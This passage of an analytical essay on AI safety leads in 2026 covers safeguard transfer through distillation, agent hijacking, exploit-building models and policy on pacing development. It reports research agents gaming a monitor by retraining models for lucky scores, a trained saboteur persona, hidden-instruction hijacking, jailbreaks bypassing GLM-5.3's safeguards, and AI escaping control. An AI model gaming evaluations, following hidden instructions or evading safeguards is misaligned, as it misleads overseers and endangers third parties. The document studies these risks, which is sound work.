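Chen and colleagues guarded against this problem better than most. They kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents and ran open-ended audits, and the improvements mostly held up on both. Agents that optimised for a single benchmark found methods that did not carry over. But the chosen methods lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the check on general ability was too coarse to reject a drop of that size. The team also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues'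 improvements did survive it, but followers who copy a method seldom have Anthropic's training setup.

A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model to try for a lucky score. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. A small team that ran the same agents without a monitor could easily mistake a lucky score for an improvement.

A laboratory can lose a safeguard between versions, even one it developed itself. In late October 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its external filters switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop dangerous biological orders, although earlier OpenAI models had refused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every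 such request. The filters had blocked these requests throughout, so ordinary use would not have revealed the problem. A follower without outside testers would probably have released the model as it was.

Some risks have no benchmark, so developers have to judge from written proposals which methods are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models do this. Experienced researchers judged proposals for safety experiments, and the study kept 92 pairs in which they considered one proposal clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance.

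Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would have agreed with the chosen answers about 77% of the time. That figure applies only after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the team had dropped pairs with similar scores and judgements made without strong confidence. Before any discussion, agreement was 53%. Followers who want to copy the most promising safety ideas therefore can't expect clear guidance from experts, let alone from a model.

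### Which traits pass from teacher to student

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude and wrote that models made this way are "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards. It gave no test results for this claim, but the claim has to be true of the separate filters that usually screen a closed model's requests and answers, because training a student model on the answers doesn't copy the filters.

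Refusals that the model itself learned can appear in its answers, where a copier can collect them. The STAR-1 results support Anthropic's claim when the copier collects answers only to copy a skill. The models distilled from R1 gave safe answers 36% to 65% of the time, while Alibaba's and Meta's own versions of similar models did so 81% to 87% of the time. DeepSeek had started from base models, which had little safety training to lose, and its 800,000 examples mostly taught reasoning, so the gap doesn't mean that distillation removed safeguards.

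The same models became safer than Alibaba's and Meta's versions when their training data included 1,000 of R1's answers to harmful requests. R1 had been given a safety policy to follow when writing those answers. So a student model can learn safe behaviour from a teacher if the copier prompts the teacher for it. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues also found that their broad copies of ChatGPT picked up its low rate of toxic language along with its style.

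The student learns only part of the teacher's behaviour this way. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers clearly damaged their students' general ability. Qwen2.5-14B lost about half its score on maths and general knowledge after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

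Pathmanathan and Huang also looked at where the remaining unsafe answers came from. They asked the students each harmful question eight times, and many students that failed once answered safely in most of the other attempts. In the unsafe answers, the student's word probabilities and internal activity were closer to those of the model before training, which showed that the old behaviour had survived. Choosing the answer out of eight that least resembled the old model cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test. However, this method requires eight answers to every question, and it lowered scores on maths and general knowledge.

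Harmful traits transfer as readily as good ones. Maiya and colleagues' 11 characters included a saboteur that hides bad advice behind a helpful manner, and they trained it with the same steps as the caring ones. Traits can even transfer through data that seems unrelated. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too, but only when both models came from the same base model. Kimi and Claude do not share one, so Kimi would be unlikely to pick up Claude's values from answers about code.

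A teacher model's safeguards may also limit which skills other developers can copy from it. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the best American models on general tests but well behind in hacking. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters, which block advanced requests about cyberattacks, had kept such answers out of Moonshot's training data. This fits the results but is a guess, since nobody outside Moonshot knows what the data contained. If the filters did slow other developers, the delay was short, since Z.ai's newest model had roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks by September.

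Anthropic's claim therefore fairly describes what happens by default. Followers can add safeguards at very little cost, so those who leave them out mostly do so by choice.

### What the followers' models do

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several Chinese models. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model, an updated R1, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In a later post on hijacking, NIST still described DeepSeek's models as the more vulnerable.

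GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had a more mixed record. NIST found that it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models did, and it would help an agent develop working cyberattacks.

Kimi K3's willingness to refuse harmful requests is harder to judge because NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured its hacking skill instead. On ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, which also gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed. Any refusal training Kimi K3 had evidently did not stop it from working on these tasks, but it may respond differently to a real criminal's request.

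Some open developers adopt published safety methods. The Swiss AI Initiative trained its open model Apertus to follow principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), and Ai2 included safety prompts in its recipe for Tülu 3. Both projects are non-commercial. The GLM-5.2 result suggests that the Chinese companies whose models come closest to the frontier put real effort into some kinds of safety and much less into others.

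### Who pays for safety

That pattern is roughly what we would expect if developers mainly build what their customers want. A company that lets an agent read its email has good reason to pay for one that resists hijacking, because the company itself would suffer the damage. It has the same reason to pay for a model that doesn't invent facts or leak private data. The incentive to reduce sycophancy is less clear, since users may enjoy flattery that harms them.

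A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack mostly protects people who never bought it. In a recent example given by the House Committee on Homeland Security, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks over a few days in September and October 2026, using an open-source hacking tool that, according to public reports, ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack harmed the banks and their customers, not DeepSeek's paying customers. The committee found that American firms choose Chinese open models for their price, their near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them. A buyer with those priorities has little reason to ask how a model handles dangerous biology questions.

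Strict refusals can lose customers. A security company that tests its clients' networks needs a model that will write attacks, so it may prefer GLM-5.2, which does. Safety training can also lower the scores on which open developers compete. It lowered chat scores in Zhang's experiment and instruction-following scores in Chen and colleagues' experiment. For a developer that spends millions on training, these losses probably matter more than the few GPU-hours that safety training takes.

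Companies also respond to pressures other than customer demand. American laboratories sell to similar buyers but still block many requests that mainly endanger third parties, out of conviction or fear of lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, a decision that is hard to explain by customer demand. Jailbreak resistance, which seems to have improved in GLM-5.2, protects third parties as well as the companies that put the model in their products.

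One assessment of one model can't distinguish between these explanations. If customer demand is the main cause, later GLM and Kimi models should improve faster at resisting hijacking than at refusing dangerous biology questions. If they improve at the same rate on both, pressure from governments or the developers' own concerns probably matter more.

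## How much time does a safety lead buy?

A safety lead is the period when only developers who use the best available safety training have the most capable systems. Those systems may still be unsafe. Defenders can use this time to prepare, the leading developers can use it to work more slowly, and their rivals can use it to adopt better safety methods. In 2026, the spread of the ability to build cyberattacks gave a fairly precise measure of how long such a lead can last.

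### How a lead ends

A lead usually ends when a less careful developer catches up, but it can also end earlier if one of the leaders releases its model's weights. That developer can then no longer filter requests or withdraw the model. The House Committee on Homeland Security estimates that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in compute. Even good safety training therefore gives much less protection against deliberate misuse once a model's weights are public.

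The length of a lead depends on whether one measures it at the frontier or at a fixed level of ability. A laboratory can have the best model for years while each ability it reaches spreads to others within months. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) argues that a government worried about attacks by terrorists or criminals has to consider the lead at a fixed level. Someone who wants to break into a power grid only needs a model that is good enough for the task, even if a better one exists.

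### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company withheld the model from commercial release and started Project Glasswing to give selected defenders access to it (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a working attack) from start to finish without human help. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

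Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months after Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's post-training included practice on cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first, and Z.ai released the weights about two weeks later.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, the American developer whose report the House chairmen cited, reported on 29 September that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. They put the interval since Mythos Preview at five months. Their report came out nearly six months after the April announcement, but attackers could download GLM-5.3's weights from about the end of August, so defenders had about 143 days, or a little under five months.

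That figure assumes that GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos Preview, and other tests suggest it did so only partly. In October the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still behind the leading closed models. Counting back from August, the gap of six to seven months that Barry measured puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

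The House committee concluded in November that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate doesn't support that conclusion for hacking in general, but both could be right, because Barry's index combines many tests and the committee relied on a judgement about one skill. The lead seems to have lasted about five months for building exploits, and it may have lasted longer for long attacks on whole networks.

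Anthropic has stronger evidence that Z.ai, which now has the skill, was less careful. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

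### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic reports that the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so restricted access gave them a head start on finding flaws. The count doesn't measure how much safer the software became, because a flaw remains open to attack until maintainers write a fix and users install it.

The later steps can fall far behind, as the early record of GLM-5.3 shows. Four days after announcing the model, Z.ai listed 2,436 findings in its register of flaws but had disclosed only 53, or about 2%, according to noze. Some of that delay is deliberate, since researchers normally give maintainers time to prepare a fix before publishing a flaw. But people also have to do much of the work. noze cites research on CyberGym, a test of AI systems on software vulnerabilities, in which 759 crashes yielded nine new flaws confirmed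 by hand, or about one for every 84 crashes.

In April, Chmura forecast that over the following months attackers would take advantage of these delays and increasingly exploit flaws that were known but not yet repaired. A model that builds exploits quickly is especially useful for this because it shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and the first attack. A hospital that takes three months to install updates could still be exposed to a flaw that Glasswing found in May and the software's maintainers fixed in July.

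Restricted access also leaves out many defenders. Z.ai argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people protect their systems. GLM-5.3 may have been the first model this good at building exploits that a small team outside Glasswing could use. But attackers got it on the same day, and many of them need to find only one open flaw.

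### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. She proposes that society use this time to build defences, instead of trying indefinitely to keep the ability from spreading. Some defences would use the latest AI models, but many would not. Her examples include training the operators of power and water systems, planning how to recover from a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She presents these as sketches and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

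The buffer can start before the first dangerous model exists, so it can be longer than the lead. Suppose tests show in January that models will soon be able to carry out a certain attack. A careful laboratory has such a model in July, and an open-weight one follows in December. The safety lead is five months, but the buffer is eleven. Defenders who need nine months to prepare will be ready by December if they start in January, but not if they start in July.

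Laboratories and governments can therefore lengthen the buffer in two ways. They can delay the spread of an ability by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports if the restrictions are limited. They can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Toner thought in 2025 that the warning for known pathogens was already clear, so by her reckoning that buffer began more than a year ago. An earlier warning doesn't restrict ordinary users, but it helps only if someone acts on it.

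A year earlier, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made the related argument that limiting the spread of advanced AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given ability at a given level of spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though they depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such lasting bottleneck, because each ability needs fewer chips every year.

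The main objection is that some defences take much longer than the lag. The House committee gives an example from telecommunications. In 2012 a congressional committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but many small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can also take several years to act. A five-month lead would be over before a bill got through its first committees, unless lawmakers had started on it well before the lead began.

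How serious this is depends on whether a defence helps before it is complete. If an improvement reaches half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 12 months, it has made 25% of them safer after five months (1 − 2^(−5/12)) and 47% after eleven. A vaccine that takes two years to develop would still protect nobody at either point. The buffer is therefore most useful for defences that organisations can install one at a time. People have to start work on other defences long before a laboratory builds the model.

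Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together. She also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is close to an example of this, because Z.ai made it by further post-training a model that was already public. Another group with enough chips and suitable tasks could have tried the same. Defenders therefore can't assume that a public model's measured ability is its limit.

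Her argument applies only to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to a highly capable system escaping its developers' control. A lead helps with this danger mainly if the leading developers use it to make their own systems safer.

### Spending the lead on caution

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that laboratories should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also said the company would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

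The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put these measures into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results as medians of very wide distributions.

| Measure | Assumed to apply | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pre-training | Once, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
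| 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | To every new model while AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | To every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months, until the same two milestones |

The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of its own length, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and start the large run with a better recipe. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The shorter wait has a larger effect because it applies repeatedly, and each model that starts late also delays the research leading to the next one. These results depend on the project's assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody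 has been able to test.

A delay of two or three days also uses up very little of Anthropic's lead. Whether it was worthwhile depends on what the company does in those six weeks. Some safety work fits easily in that time. Chen and colleagues gave AI agents up to 48 hours to work on each of several failures, such as deception, so a laboratory could run 21 such searches in a row in six weeks. But those agents worked on failures that researchers could already measure, and six weeks may do little for a problem that nobody yet knows how to test for.

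Longer delays could use up the whole lead. If American laboratories waited 60 to 90 days and Chinese ones didn't, the modelled delay would be up to five months, which is as long as the lead in building exploits. The real loss would probably be smaller, because followers learn from the leaders and would slow down too. Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Pausing releases also gives rivals fewer chances to train on the models' answers, so it may protect a lead in a way that pausing training doesn't.

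Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a lead of several months will not be enough, however laboratories use it. If about a year is enough, the lead could provide much of that time, and how laboratories use it matters a great deal.

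### Keeping safety methods secret, publishing them or requiring them

A laboratory that keeps a capability method secret may delay its rivals. Keeping a safety method secret usually doesn't, because rivals can reach the same level of ability without it. When they do, their models are less safe and the safety lead ends. But if they have adopted the leader's safety methods by then, the lead can continue even though more developers have the ability.

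Publishing a safety method helps competitors more when the method also makes a model more useful. RLHF did this, and publishing it helped rivals build better products. Narrower methods, such as STAR-1 and those that Chen and colleagues' agents found, seem to offer competitors little beyond a safer model, because they weaken some of the model's other skills.

Some details are better kept private. Other developers could train on the exact questions in a safety test, and a full description of a misuse filter could help attackers avoid it. A laboratory can publish how it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests without revealing either.

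Amodei expects publication to start what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety methods once they are public, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he has a stake in the conclusion.

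GLM-5.3 shows the limits of relying on published safety research. Z.ai could draw on several years of this research, but the safeguards it added to the model failed against simple attacks. When one careless release is enough to spread a dangerous ability, publishing also works only if nearly every developer acts on the research. If five developers reach that ability and each has an independent 80% chance of training its model well, the chance that all five do so is 0.8^5, or 33%.

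A legal requirement could reach developers who have no commercial reason to protect people who aren't their customers. Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and that government agencies or licensed organisations test the models. External evaluators would also work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all three ideas. He also agrees that governments should be able to block a dangerous model, although he expects disputes over such decisions because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

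Such a law would work better if it required results rather than a particular method. A rule that every developer must use Constitutional AI would soon be out of date, and a developer could follow it badly. A limit on how often simple attacks succeed would let developers choose their own methods. GLM-5.3 would have exceeded that limit, because such attacks succeeded against it 64% to 100% of the time. Regulators would have to keep changing the attacks, or developers would train against the known ones.

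But an American law has little power over a developer in China. Z.ai was already on the US Entity List when it released GLM-5.3, and anyone could still download the model. Legal requirements can keep the leading American laboratories careful, and publishing safety methods can make it cheaper for Z.ai to be careful too, but only Z.ai or the Chinese government can decide whether it will be. Publishing a method takes weeks, while a law can take years and an agreement with China may never come. Laboratories therefore have good reason to publish most of their safety methods now, before the next follower catches up.
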